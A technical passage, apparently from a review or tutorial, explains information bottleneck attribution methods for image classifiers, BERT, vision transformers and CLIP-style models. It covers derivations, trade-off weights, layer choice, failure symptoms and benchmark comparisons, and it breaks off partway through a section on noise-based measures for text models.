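An exact information bottleneck at this layer would maximise I[Y;Z] − β I[R;Z], where Y is the label. Cross-entropy replaces the first term, as in the loss of Alemi and colleagues. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the two objectives have the same optimum for inputs close to the one we explain, under further assumptions.

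The second term is the mutual information in its KL form:

I[R;Z] = E_R[ KL(P(Z|R)‖P(Z)) ]

P(Z) has no usable formula, because we would have to integrate over every set of activations the layer can produce. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a reference distribution Q(Z), in which every activation is independent and follows N(μ,σ²). To see what this changes, we split the logarithm inside the divergence:

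ln[p(z|r)/p(z)] = ln[p(z|r)/q(z)] − ln[p(z)/q(z)]

We then average both sides over r and z. The first term on the right becomes E_R[KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z))]. The second depends only on z, and averaging p(z|r) over all r gives p(z), so it becomes KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)). Together they give

I[R;Z] = E_R[ KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) ] − KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)) ≤ E_R[ KL(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)) ]

The method drops the term KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)). Since a KL divergence is never negative, the remaining term can only overestimate the mutual information, and the overestimate is exactly the dropped term. Because Q treats the activations as independent, we can divide the dropped term further:

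KL(P(Z)‖Q(Z)) = KL(P(Z)‖∏P(Zᵢ)) + Σ KL(P(Zᵢ)‖Q(Zᵢ))

The first part measures how strongly the activations depend on each other. The second measures how far each activation individually departs from N(μ,σ²). In the earlier example of two identical activations at λ = 0.5, the scores sum to 1.28 bits, while the true information is 0.79 bits. Of the 0.49 surplus bits, 0.21 come from the dependence and 0.28 from the two activations' individual departures from N(μ,σ²).

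The score overestimates the information by more as the number of dependent activations grows. With 100 identical copies at λ = 0.5, each with its own noise, the average score is 64 bits, but the true information is 3.3 bits. Real channels are not identical, but Schulz and colleagues say that independence will generally not hold, and Elflein's review of the method, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, calls it a strong assumption for convolutional features. Elflein concludes that regions with high scores need careful interpretation because some of them may be irrelevant to the decision.

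"Restricting the Flow: Information Bottlenecks for Attribution" justifies using a normal distribution for Z because activations after linear and convolutional layers tend to be roughly normal. This is plausible for conv4_1 in VGG-16, where the library's example inserts the bottleneck before the ReLU. The blocks of ResNet-50 end in a ReLU, so the activations after conv3_4 are never negative, while the noise can be. The image-dependent mask shifts the distribution of Z further. If an activation is +1 or −1 equally often, and the mask keeps it only when it is +1 and otherwise replaces it with noise of mean 0, the mean of Z is 0.5 instead of 0.

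The inequality also holds only for the average over all images. For one image, the score can be lower than the corresponding term of the mutual information. For example, if an activation r is normally distributed and λ = 0.5 in every image, the true distribution of Z has a variance of 0.5. At r = 0 the score is 0.46 bits and the exact term is 0.14, but at r = 2 the score is 1.18 bits and the exact term is 1.58. The map of a single image is therefore not an upper bound at every position, although a score of exactly zero still means that only noise passed through.

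### Choosing the trade-off weight

With the starting mask, the average KL term is about 5 nats, so the sum over all k = 401,408 activations is about 2 million nats, while a network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of 6.9 nats. Dividing the weight by k corrects this mismatch, because with β = 10/k the weighted sum equals ten times the average KL term. The same setting is then also a reasonable starting point for layers of different sizes.

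Schulz and colleagues tested several weights on ResNet-50. The table gives the average information loss per activation and the share of images the network classified correctly with the noise on. The readout version uses a trained selector instead of fitting a mask to each image.

| Weight β | Per-image fit: information loss | Per-image fit: accuracy | Readout: information loss | Readout: accuracy |
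|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 100% | 1.822 | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

The absolute values are uncertain, because Schulz and colleagues list an information loss of 2.5 for the starting mask, while their formula gives 5.0 nats. If we still take 0.098 to be in nats, the mask at 10/k passes about 57,000 bits per image, or 1.1 bits per pixel. At most 10 of these bits are about the label, and the rest is overestimation or other information about the activations.

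The table also shows why high weights fail. At 10/k, an average of 0.098 nats adds about 1 to the loss. At 100/k, the same amount of information would add 9.8, which is more than the cross-entropy of giving every class equal probability, so fitting removes evidence that the network needs. At 1000/k, it would add 98. Even if the network assigned the class a probability of one in a billion under pure noise, the cross-entropy would be only 21, so discarding all the information gives a lower loss. From this weight upwards, Schulz and colleagues obtained a uniform map and a class probability of 0.

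They found that lowering β from 1/k to 0.1/k let more information through but left the map looking similar. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* objects that changing β can produce entirely different explanations.

That 2025 paper proposes a competing method for image-text models. The two findings are compatible if a tenfold change in the weight matters little when the weight is low but a great deal near the point of collapse. Fitting maps at 1/k, 10/k and 100/k shows how close a given image is to that point.

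With the noise on, accuracy at weights up to 10/k is far above the network's normal 76%, because the fit is given the correct label and can remove evidence for competing classes. For an image that the network normally gets wrong, the map shows evidence for a label the network did not choose. To explain the actual decision, we should use the predicted class in the cross-entropy. Even then, as with the mask methods of 2017 to 2019, the masked network may be more confident than the original one.

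Two programming mistakes have the same effect as a weight that is too high. The IBA library divides β by k by default, so the value to enter is 10. Switching this division off but leaving β at 10 makes the weight 401,408 times too large. The other mistake is to pass the network's probabilities to a loss function that applies softmax again. With 1,000 classes, the cross-entropy can then only range from 5.9 to 6.9, so evidence for the class can lower the loss by at most 1 nat. At a weight of 10/k, the information term adds about the same amount to the loss, so keeping the information does little to reduce the total.

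### Choosing the layer

For a 224 × 224 image, the four groups of layers in ResNet-50 end in grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions per side. Each position in the last grid covers 32 × 32 pixels, so enlarging its map to the size of the image produces blurred patches. Schulz and colleagues add noise at the end of the second group, conv3_4, and warn that the lower resolution of later layers makes the map blurrier.

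Placing the bottleneck too early causes a different problem. Zhang and colleagues moved it in VGG-16 from conv4_1 back to conv1_1 for a photo with a broom. The closer it was to the input, the more evenly the scores spread over the image, including a trash can, and the more the broom faded. They attribute this to the upper bound, which overestimates the information more in early layers, so the fit removes too much. They illustrate this with only one photo, but the explanation is consistent with the calculation with identical copies, since neighbouring activations in early layers are strongly correlated.

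*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* describes the same compromise for detectors of manipulated video.

This 2025 paper chose block 4 of Xception and layer 9 of VGG11 by visually comparing maps, after layers closer to the output gave diffuse ones. Choosing by eye favours maps that look clear, which may not be the most accurate. Comparing a few candidate layers with deletion and insertion tests is safer.

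Even at a good layer, the map looks more precise than it is. An activation at conv4_1 in VGG-16 depends on an area of 60 × 60 pixels, but the map assigns its bits to the 8 × 8 pixels at the centre. A high score beside an object may therefore come from the object itself. Masking the high-scoring pixels directly would show whether it does.

### Predicting the mask with a readout network

The readout version produces its mask in two passes:

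1. The classifier processes the image without noise. The readout network collects activations from several depths and resizes them to the grid of the bottleneck layer. For ResNet-50, these come from the end of each of the four groups and from the final classification layer.
2. Three 1 × 1 convolutions, with ReLU between them and a sigmoid at the end, turn the collected activations into a mask. The classifier then runs again with the bottleneck in place.

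A 1 × 1 convolution only combines values at the same position, but the activations from late layers summarise large parts of the image. The mask at a middle layer can therefore depend on features detected in later layers. The loss, blur and bit calculation are the same as in the per-image version.

Schulz and colleagues trained the readout network on the ImageNet training set with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, batches of 16 images and β = 10/k. They report 20 epochs in the text but 10 in their list of settings. With about 1.28 million images, 20 epochs take 25.6 million noisy runs, the same number the per-image version needs to make 256,000 maps. Training a readout network therefore saves computation only if we need more than 256,000 maps, or more than 128,000 with 10 epochs.

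The readout network does not receive the label when it predicts a mask, so it removes evidence against the correct class less reliably than the per-image version. This probably explains why its accuracy in the table stays close to the normal 76% at low weights and falls to 66.0% at 10/k, where the per-image version reaches 98.4%. It also has no input for a target class, so a user cannot request the evidence for the second most likely label. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version in the paper and the IBA documentation because it performed better and needs only the layer's means and variances.

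### Recognising a failed map

Every map should be accompanied by the class probability computed with the fitted noise switched on, which the library has a function for. If this probability is near 0, the map does not explain the decision. The colour scale should show bits, because many plotting programs stretch the values to the full colour range, which makes tiny differences in an almost uniform map look like structure.

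| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same score everywhere, class probability near 0 | Weight too high | Lower β, then check the division by k and the softmax |
| Regular dots or a grid | Stride or pooling after the bottleneck | Blur the mask during the fit |
| Broad patches that extend past the object | Layer too late | Move to a layer with a finer grid |
| Scores spread over the image while the object fades | Layer too early | Move to a later layer |
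| A few isolated, extremely high scores | Activations with almost no variance | Use more images for the statistics or raise the minimum standard deviation |
| Same map after the classifier has changed | TensorFlow copy still has the old weights | Update the copy and estimate the statistics again |
| Different regions in repeated runs | Random noise, or several regions with the same evidence | Repeat the fit and compare the runs |

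Schulz and colleagues report that maps may vary slightly between runs even when the image contains a single object. The large steps contribute to this variation. For an activation at α = 0, one step changes the mask value from 0.5 to either 0.73 or 0.27, and the direction may depend on the noise samples.

The variation can be greater when an image contains several objects of the same class. One sheep may be enough for the label "sheep", so the fit may discard some of the evidence from the others. Averaging ten fits takes 1,000 noisy passes through the network and gives a more stable map, but it can hide this redundancy. If half of the fits keep the left sheep and half keep the right one, the average shows both at medium strength, as if the classifier needed a little of each. The separate maps show that either sheep is enough.

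## Adapting the internal bottleneck to pixels, transformers and image-text models

The procedure of Schulz and colleagues needs a hidden layer whose positions correspond to places in the image, and a class label whose probability the fit can preserve. Convolutional classifiers have both, although the maps are coarse. In text models and transformers, each position takes in information from the others, and a model that matches images with captions has no class label. Later methods change individual steps to address these problems.

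### Carrying the bottleneck back to the pixels

A bottleneck in a late layer gives a blurred map, and one in an early layer spreads the scores over irrelevant areas. Zhang and colleagues avoid this compromise with InputIBA. They first fit a bottleneck at a deep layer, where the normal reference distribution is a better approximation, and then use the result to choose a reference distribution for the pixels. For VGG-16, the procedure runs as follows:

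1. Fit the usual bottleneck at conv4_1. With the fitted mask, the layer passes on noisy activations, Z*.
2. Fit a pixel mask λ_G, together with the mean and standard deviation of the pixel noise, so that the noisy image produces activations at conv4_1 that are distributed like Z*. A second network learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the fit adjusts the mask to make this difficult. This takes 20 epochs with 200 samples of Z*.
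3. Fit another pixel mask Λ for 60 steps, using cross-entropy plus a KL penalty with a trade-off weight of 20. The final map shows Λ.

The penalty in step 3 depends on the mask from step 2. For a pixel with standardised value r, let a = λ_G·Λ. The reference distribution has mean a·r and standard deviation 1−a, which gives

KL = ln[(1−a)/(1−Λ)] + [(1−Λ)² + r²(Λ−a)²] / [2(1−a)²] − ½

This is the first section's formula for one activation when λ_G = 0, and the penalty is zero for every Λ when λ_G = 1. For a pixel with r = 2 and Λ = 0.5, the penalty falls from 1.18 bits at λ_G = 0 to 0.04 bits at λ_G = 0.9, so keeping a pixel that step 2 selected adds almost nothing to the penalty.

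A map of these KL terms would be close to zero on the pixels that step 2 selected, so it makes sense to show the mask instead. The penalty is also no longer an upper bound on the mutual information, because that bound requires one reference distribution for all images and InputIBA uses a different one for each. InputIBA therefore gives a detailed ranking of the pixels but not a number of bits.

Zhang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 2,000 ImageNet images. They measured localisation on 1,000 images by summing the scores inside a human-drawn box, dividing by the number of pixels above a threshold, and averaging over thresholds.

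| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Localisation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| Bottleneck at conv4_1 | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

InputIBA halves the deletion score of the hidden-layer bottleneck but does not improve insertion. The deletion test turned pixels black, ten at a time. With a fine-grained map, this scatters black dots over the object, and the classifier's output may change because of the dots as well as the missing evidence. The localisation measure also favours fine detail. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, scores well on this measure, although earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that the method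 reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring pixels from CIFAR10, a dataset of small photos, and retrained the classifier on what was left. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better than InputIBA in this test until the researchers smoothed the InputIBA maps. The tests therefore do not establish that the added detail is more accurate. Computing an InputIBA map takes 24 seconds on one GPU.

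The case for InputIBA is stronger for networks whose hidden positions do not correspond to parts of the input. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. A bottleneck after the last layer gave high scores to all the words in their example, probably because each position also summarises the words before it. When they applied InputIBA to the word vectors at the input, it picked out relevant words, as did LIME.

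### Scoring words in BERT

BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes a vector for each token through 12 layers. Attention lets each vector take in information from the others, so after several layers a vector no longer represents only its own word. In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) nevertheless placed the bottleneck in a hidden layer and tested whether the scores still identified the right words.

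They fine-tuned BERT for each task, then fitted a mask for every component of the token vectors after one layer, with the same kind of noise and loss as Schulz and colleagues. A token's score is the sum of the KL terms of its components. To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring tokens from the text and ran the original model without the bottleneck. The table shows how far the probability of the target class fell after they removed the top 11% of tokens, using scores from a bottleneck after layer 9.

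| Dataset | Bottleneck | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| MNLI matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 | 0.106 |
| MNLI mismatched (same task, other kinds of text) | 0.367 | 0.233 | 0.260 | 0.106 |
| RTE (similar task, smaller dataset) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 | 0.008 |

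The bottleneck leads clearly on IMDB and MNLI and narrowly on RTE, but it comes last of the three methods on AG News. The drops on AG News are all small, possibly because a news article contains many words that reveal its topic, so removing a few changes little.

Jiang and colleagues also compared layers on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found the scores most useful after layers 1, 8 and 9. At layer 1 the tokens are still distinct, so the bottleneck probably measures the sentiment of individual words. For layers 8 and 9, the paper cites work on stopping BERT early, which found that predictions from these layers are not much worse than the full model's. The IMDB result in the table may be somewhat flattering, because layer 9 is among the best layers on that dataset.

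In one positive review, "liked" and "intrigued" had the highest scores at most layers. In a pair of contradictory sentences, "never" stood out only from layer 7 onwards. A low score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use a word.

The trade-off weight β can also be too low. At 10⁻⁶ or less, the scores performed about as well as the activations themselves. The map still looks normal, even though the fit has contributed nothing to it. We should expect this if the mask stays almost fully open everywhere, since the KL terms then differ only in how unusual each activation is.

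### Bottlenecks at several layers of a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. Many such models add a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information from the patches for the final prediction. Suppose that by layer 6 the class token contains all the information from a dog's ear that the prediction requires. A bottleneck after layer 9 can then replace the ear's vector with noise without affecting the prediction. A map of the patches cannot show this evidence because it is now in the class token.

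In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) object more generally that attribution at a single layer misses part of the evidence. Their method, CoIBA, targets a range of layers, 4 to 12 in a base-size model and 8 to 24 in a large one. In the ear example, a bottleneck at layer 4 would add noise before the class token has finished collecting evidence, so the noise could still change the prediction.

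For each targeted layer l, Hong and colleagues bound I[Z_l; Z_{l−1}], the information that the layer's output carries about the previous layer's output, using the same derivation as the single-layer method. The same evidence can pass through many layers, so adding up these terms would count it repeatedly and would not give the number of bits the model uses. The remaining settings are those of Schulz and colleagues.

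Hong and colleagues report more faithful maps and state that the discarded activations are unnecessary for the decision in every targeted layer. This has to mean that they are unnecessary given what remains, as in the example of the two sheep. Adding noise to several layers also takes the model further from its normal operation than adding it to one.

Researchers can also build such limits into a vision transformer during training. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for the information that attention passes on.

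### Using a caption in place of a label

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, has one encoder that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for a text. Both vectors, called embeddings, lie in the same space, and their cosine similarity measures how well the image and the text match. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) introduces a method called M2IB. Because no class label is available, M2IB uses the caption's embedding as the target for the image, and the image's embedding as the target for the caption.

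To explain the image, let Z be the noisy activations in the image encoder, X the image and E the embedding of the caption. The objective is

maximise I(Z;E) − β I(Z;X)

The second term has the usual upper bound. For the first, Wang and colleagues assume that, given z, E follows a normal distribution centred on g(z), the image embedding that the encoder computes from the noisy activations. Its log density is −½‖E−g(z)‖² plus a constant. Both embeddings have length 1, so ‖E−g(z)‖² = 2 − 2cos(E, g(z)), and the log density equals the cosine similarity plus a constant. The fit therefore solves

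minimise −average over noise of cos(E, g(z)) + β·KL

Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a trade-off weight that works for a classifier may be far too high here. M2IB also uses N(0,1) as the reference for all activations and treats noise strength as a setting. This avoids measuring the layer's statistics on thousands of images, but the noise may not match the scale of the activations.

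Wang and colleagues tested M2IB on a version of CLIP that divides the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels, with the bottleneck after layer 9. They multiplied each image by its map and recorded the average drop in similarity to the caption and the share of image-caption pairs for which the similarity rose. The two measures need to be read together because a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, which gives a perfect drop of zero even though the similarity never rises.

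On 2,000 web images, the similarity rose for 41.6% of the pairs with M2IB, compared with 37.4% with the best competitor, an attention-based method. The average drop matched that of RISE within the margin of error. On 500 chest X-rays, with a CLIP model fine-tuned for radiology, M2IB was better on both measures. The similarity rose for 45.9% of the pairs, compared with 35.1% with a simple gradient map.

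M2IB did worse than RISE on text. When Wang and colleagues kept only the top half of the tokens in the radiology captions, the similarity rose for 57.2% of the pairs with RISE and 35.5% with M2IB. They explain that perturbation methods such as RISE can try nearly every combination of words in a short caption. RISE needs about 2,300 passes and 7.8 seconds per pair, compared with 100 passes and 1.2 seconds for M2IB, but the extra seconds are worth it for a single short caption.

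The X-rays also came with boxes around the findings that the captions describe. The highest-scoring quarter of the M2IB map overlapped with these boxes by 22.6%, against 21.7% for the attention-based method. Wang and colleagues attribute the low values partly to the model, which was not trained to locate findings, and partly to the boxes, which fit the irregular shapes in the maps poorly. Even so, M2IB is hardly better than the alternatives at finding what the caption describes.

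In photos of the sea and of a bridge, M2IB highlighted only part of the object. A lower β enlarged the highlighted area, so its size does not measure how much of the object CLIP needs. Wang and colleagues warn that the maps are sensitive to the settings, which they choose with a test that retrains the model.

### Removing the noise and the trade-off weight

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* raises two further objections to M2IB. The random noise makes the maps vary between runs, and a map cannot show evidence against a match because KL terms cannot be negative. In the paper's example photo of a dog and a cat, M2IB highlights the cat's face even when the text refers to the dog.

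The method it proposes, NIB, multiplies all activations z of a layer by a single number λ. It lets the variance of the noise go to zero and moves λ from 0 to 1. The score of position i is

A_i = sum over channels of ∫₀¹ z_ic · ∂cos/∂(λz_ic) dλ

where cos is the similarity between the caption and the image embedding computed from λz. The scores of all positions add up to the similarity with the full activations minus the similarity with all activations at zero. A position that lowers the similarity can have a negative score. There is no β to choose and no randomness.

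Without noise, however, there is no bottleneck, because we can recover z exactly by dividing by λ whenever λ is above 0. The paper proves that an upper bound on the information rises with λ for a fixed amount of noise, but as the noise disappears, this bound becomes infinite for every λ above 0. The NIB formula is the same as Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a straight path from a baseline to the input, but applied to a hidden layer with zero as the baseline. NIB scores are therefore shares of the similarity and cannot be read as bits.

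NIB may still produce better maps. On ImageNet, its average drop for images was 0.90, compared with 1.16 for M2IB, and the similarity rose for 53.1% of the pairs, compared with 49.4%. The two methods scored nearly the same for images on Flickr8k, a dataset of photos with captions. NIB's improvement over M2IB was much larger for text, with a drop of 0.42 on ImageNet compared with 2.60. NIB was also about three times as fast.

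These results use ten steps to approximate the integral. More steps should make the approximation more accurate, but they made the text results worse. On Flickr8k, the drop rose from 0.38 with 5 steps to 0.83 with 20, still well below M2IB's 2.08. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the coarse approximation, which the theory does not explain. The best layer also differs between the two encoders. On ImageNet, layer 3 gave the lowest drop for images, but the drop for text was 2.37 at that layer and 0.42 at layer 9.

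### Captions that do not match the image

M2IB and NIB both assume that the caption describes the image. If it doesn't, M2IB still looks for whatever in the image brings the image and caption embeddings closer together. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, call the result a forced explanation. They cite a study of a large video dataset in which more than half of the clips did not match their captions.

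Let S be a hidden variable that says whether and how a pair matches, φ the share of matched content in the data, and Y the target from the other modality. Huang and colleagues split the term that the bottleneck maximises into three parts:

I(Z;Y) = φ·I_match(Z;Y) + (1−φ)·I_mismatch(Z;Y) + I(Z;Y;S)

The first part is the information Z gives about Y through genuine matches. The second comes from accidental correlations. For example, if a travel website puts the caption "book now" under every beach photo, the sand predicts the caption even though the caption doesn't describe it. The third part is defined as I(Z;Y) − I(Z;Y|S), the difference knowing S makes.

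Suppose Z and Y are one bit each, identical in half of the data and independent in the other half. The first part is then 0.5 bits and the second is zero. Over all the data, Z and Y agree 75% of the time, so I(Z;Y) is only 0.19 bits and the third part is −0.31 bits. Mixing in unrelated captions can therefore hide information even without accidental correlations.

The equation always holds, but it describes a whole dataset, whereas M2IB fits a separate mask to each image-caption pair. For attribution, a wrong caption therefore affects only the M2IB map of its own pair, where the fit rewards any similarity between the image and the caption.

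As a remedy, Huang and colleagues give each pair its own variance σ², which a small network predicts during the fit. With E now standing for the squared distance between the two embeddings and d for their number of components, the objective they derive is

minimise (d/2) ln σ² + E/(2σ²) + β·KL

For a given squared distance E, the best variance is σ² = E/d. A pair with four times the squared distance gets four times the variance, so its fit term has a quarter of the weight relative to the KL penalty, and more of its map fades. The logarithm keeps σ² from growing without limit. The predicted σ also sets the bottleneck's noise strength, so unreliable pairs receive more noise.

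The main text of *TIB* replaces the negative squared distance in the fit term with a general similarity. With a positive cosine similarity, this objective would fall without limit as σ² approaches zero, so an implementation should use the distance. The final version also multiplies the first two terms by σ^(2α), treated as a constant when computing gradients, to stabilise the fit. At α = 1, this factor would cancel the reduced weight of unreliable pairs.

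Huang and colleagues ran a controlled test on photos from RefCOCO, a dataset that marks the object each caption refers to. They paired each photo with its original caption, a version with details left out, and a version with a correct detail replaced by a wrong one. The table shows the overlap between the map and the marked object, averaged over five runs.

| Caption | TIB | M2IB | NIB |
|---|---|---|---|
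| Original | 16.3% | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Details left out | 14.2% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| One detail wrong | 11.8% | 8.7% | 7.1% |

TIB leads M2IB by 2.1 percentage points with the original captions and by 3.1 when the captions contain a wrong detail. At most 1 point of the lead can therefore be due to the mismatch, which is about the standard deviation of TIB between runs. NIB does worse than M2IB here, although it did better in its own paper, which used different tests.

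An overlap score also cannot show whether the method produces no explanation when none is warranted, because a map that highlights the object scores well even when the caption is wrong. Huang and colleagues provide more direct evidence with examples of completely mismatched image-caption pairs for which the TIB map fades, but these cover only a few images.

On 5,000 pairs from each of several real datasets, TIB did better than M2IB and NIB on most measures. For images from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images, TIB's average drop was 1.00, against 1.03 for NIB and 1.11 for M2IB. For the captions, M2IB had the lowest drop, at 0.90 against 1.10 for TIB. TIB's lead over NIB was larger on Flickr8k images, with a drop of 1.19 against 1.49.

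Huang and colleagues also replaced the predicted variance with a fixed one. Similarity then rose for a smaller share of pairs, down 4.2 points for matching captions and 4.1 points for captions with a wrong detail, so on this measure the predicted variance helps just as much with matching captions. The average drop supports their explanation better, since it worsened by 0.12 for matching captions and 0.47 for captions with a wrong detail.

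The predicted variance may be most useful as a warning. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of RefCOCO pairs with the highest variance, the overlap rose from 16.3% to 18.1%. But a high variance can also mean that a correct caption is hard to match. They had a language model rewrite captions in vaguer terms, turning "a busy bus station" into a transit hub with numerous travellers. The variance of these pairs started high but fell substantially with more fitting steps, while it stayed high for captions with a wrong detail. Before discarding a pair as mismatched, we should extend the fit beyond the standard ten steps and check whether the variance falls.

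## Putting noise of different strength directly on pixels and words

The bottleneck methods weaken a signal while adding noise to it. We can also add noise without weakening the input, and measure how much we can add to each component before a chosen internal feature changes. If weak noise on a pixel is enough to change the feature, the feature depends on that pixel's exact value. This measurement needs no label and works at any layer, unlike InputIBA, which fits pixel noise to preserve the class label.

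### Fitting the tolerated noise

Let x be an input with n components and h(x) the activations of one layer. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, add independent normal noise with standard deviation σᵢ to each component. They look for the noise with the highest entropy that changes the activations by a fixed amount ε on average:

maximise Σ log σᵢ, subject to: average of ‖h(x + noise) − h(x)‖² = ε

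The score of component i is the entropy of its noise, log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe). A high score means that the layer has discarded much of the information about the component's exact value. The pixels that the layer uses therefore get low scores, whereas most attribution maps give such pixels high scores.

For example, a feature might be a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 2, 1 and 0.1. The expected squared change in the feature is Σ wᵢ²σᵢ². For a given value of this sum, the entropy is highest when every input contributes equally to it, which makes each σᵢ proportional to 1/|wᵢ|.

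| Weight | Tolerated noise σ at ε = 0.03 | Score relative to the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 bit higher |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.3 bits higher |

Only differences between scores are meaningful. The first input's score is −2.3 bits, but measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 would add 8 bits to every score. An input with zero weight can take unlimited noise without changing the output, so an implementation needs an upper limit on σ.

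If the noise is weak enough, any smooth network behaves like a linear one near x, and σᵢ is inversely proportional to the size of the gradient with respect to component i. The score is then minus the logarithm of the gradient size, plus a constant, so it ranks the pixels exactly as a gradient map would.

With stronger noise, the score also reflects how the model behaves further from x. Suppose a feature is max(0, x−1) and the input is x = 0. The gradient there is zero, so a gradient map marks the input as irrelevant. But noise with σ = 0.67 pushes x past 1 about 7% of the time, which causes an expected squared change of about 0.01 in the feature. For an input with weight 1 in a linear feature, noise with σ = 0.1 causes the same change. The score is therefore 2.7 bits higher for the thresholded input than for the linear one, but still finite.

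Ma and colleagues keep ε small and assume that the network is approximately linear within that range, so the scores of pixels with a strong effect should be close to the logarithm of the gradient. The noise is more informative about pixels with a weak effect, because there it grows until it leaves the linear range.

### Comparing layers, and what a decoder can recover

The same ε can be a large change in one layer and a tiny one in another, because activations differ in scale. Ma and colleagues therefore measure how much the layer changes when every pixel receives the same weak noise, with a variance of 0.01. They call this expected squared change δ² and set ε to 1.5δ². In practice they minimise

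average of ‖h(x + noise) − h(x)‖²/δ² − λ Σ log σᵢ

and adjust λ until the change reaches the target.

They checked the normalisation on a VGG-16 trained to classify bird photos from the CUB200-2011 dataset. They divided the weights of one layer by 4 and multiplied those of the next layer by 4, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The magnitudes of gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the noise scores did not, because the rescaling changes the numerator and δ² in their formula by the same factor. A gradient map divided by its own overall size would also stay the same.

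The normalisation also limits what a comparison between layers can show. In the linear range, multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change a layer's total score, which depends only on how unevenly the layer responds to its inputs. For example, a layer that copies three pixels gets the same score as one that outputs only their sum, even though only the first preserves the whole input. The scores match because the pixels have equal influence in both layers, so each pixel tolerates noise with σ ≈ 0.12.

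Independent noise misses this loss because it cannot raise one pixel while lowering another by the same amount. Ma and colleagues use the sum to illustrate the need for a second measure, which they call reconstruction uncertainty. They train a decoder network to rebuild the image from the layer's activations, then choose the input noise that makes the decoder's output vary most within the same limit on feature change. A pixel's score is the logarithm of the typical error in its rebuilt value, plus the same constant as before.

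The two measures can differ in either direction. In the sum, the layer uses every pixel but the decoder can recover none of them. The decoder can also use a neighbour of the same colour to recover a pixel that the layer ignores. As with conditional removal, low reconstruction uncertainty is therefore not evidence that the network uses the pixel. Reconstruction uncertainty also depends on how good the decoder is.

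Ma and colleagues compared nine networks on the bird photos and on CIFAR-10. Deep networks usually discarded more information than shallow ones by both measures. Networks trained to classify images and networks trained to reconstruct them had similar noise scores. This is surprising if the score measures lost information, but less so if it measures uneven sensitivity.

In the most useful experiment, Ma and colleagues damaged several residual networks in a known way by inserting a block with only eight channels and no skip connection, then retrained them. The damaged networks usually discarded more information, with a marked increase at the inserted block. Pruning a VGG-16 network had the opposite effect on the noise scores, and the decoder recovered about as much as before. Ma and colleagues suggest that the pruned network may be more sensitive to noise or adversarial attacks, but the scores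 alone do not establish this.

### Information about words

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, apply the same idea to text. They add noise to the word embeddings, the vectors through which words enter the network, and give each word a single noise strength σᵢ for all K components of its vector. With s as the original hidden state, Φ(x + noise) as the noisy one and σ_S² as the variance of the hidden state, they minimise

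−Σ log σᵢ + (1/(Kλ)) · average of ‖Φ(x + noise) − s‖²/σ_S²

Guan and colleagues distinguish the information a hidden state holds about a word from the word's importance for the prediction. A hidden state may encode a word precisely even if later layers do not use that information. They derive the score from mutual information by assuming the words are independent and the noisy embeddings approximate the inputs compatible with the hidden state.

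The result does not measure the number of bits in a word. The entropy of the noise is K log σᵢ plus a constant, so with the 768-component embeddings of one of their networks, doubling σᵢ adds 768 bits. Identifying one word in a vocabulary of 30,000 takes fewer than 15 bits. Noisy embeddings mostly lie between the embeddings of actual words, so the count includes differences that cannot occur between real sentences. Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by mapping σᵢ itself.

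The first test of the method used an LSTM trained to reverse sequences of four letters, because it is roughly known which letters each step of that task needs. The map showed that the last hidden layer held the letters just produced and the part of the input where they occur. Gradients and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's masks showed the same pattern less clearly. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through the network, did not show it.

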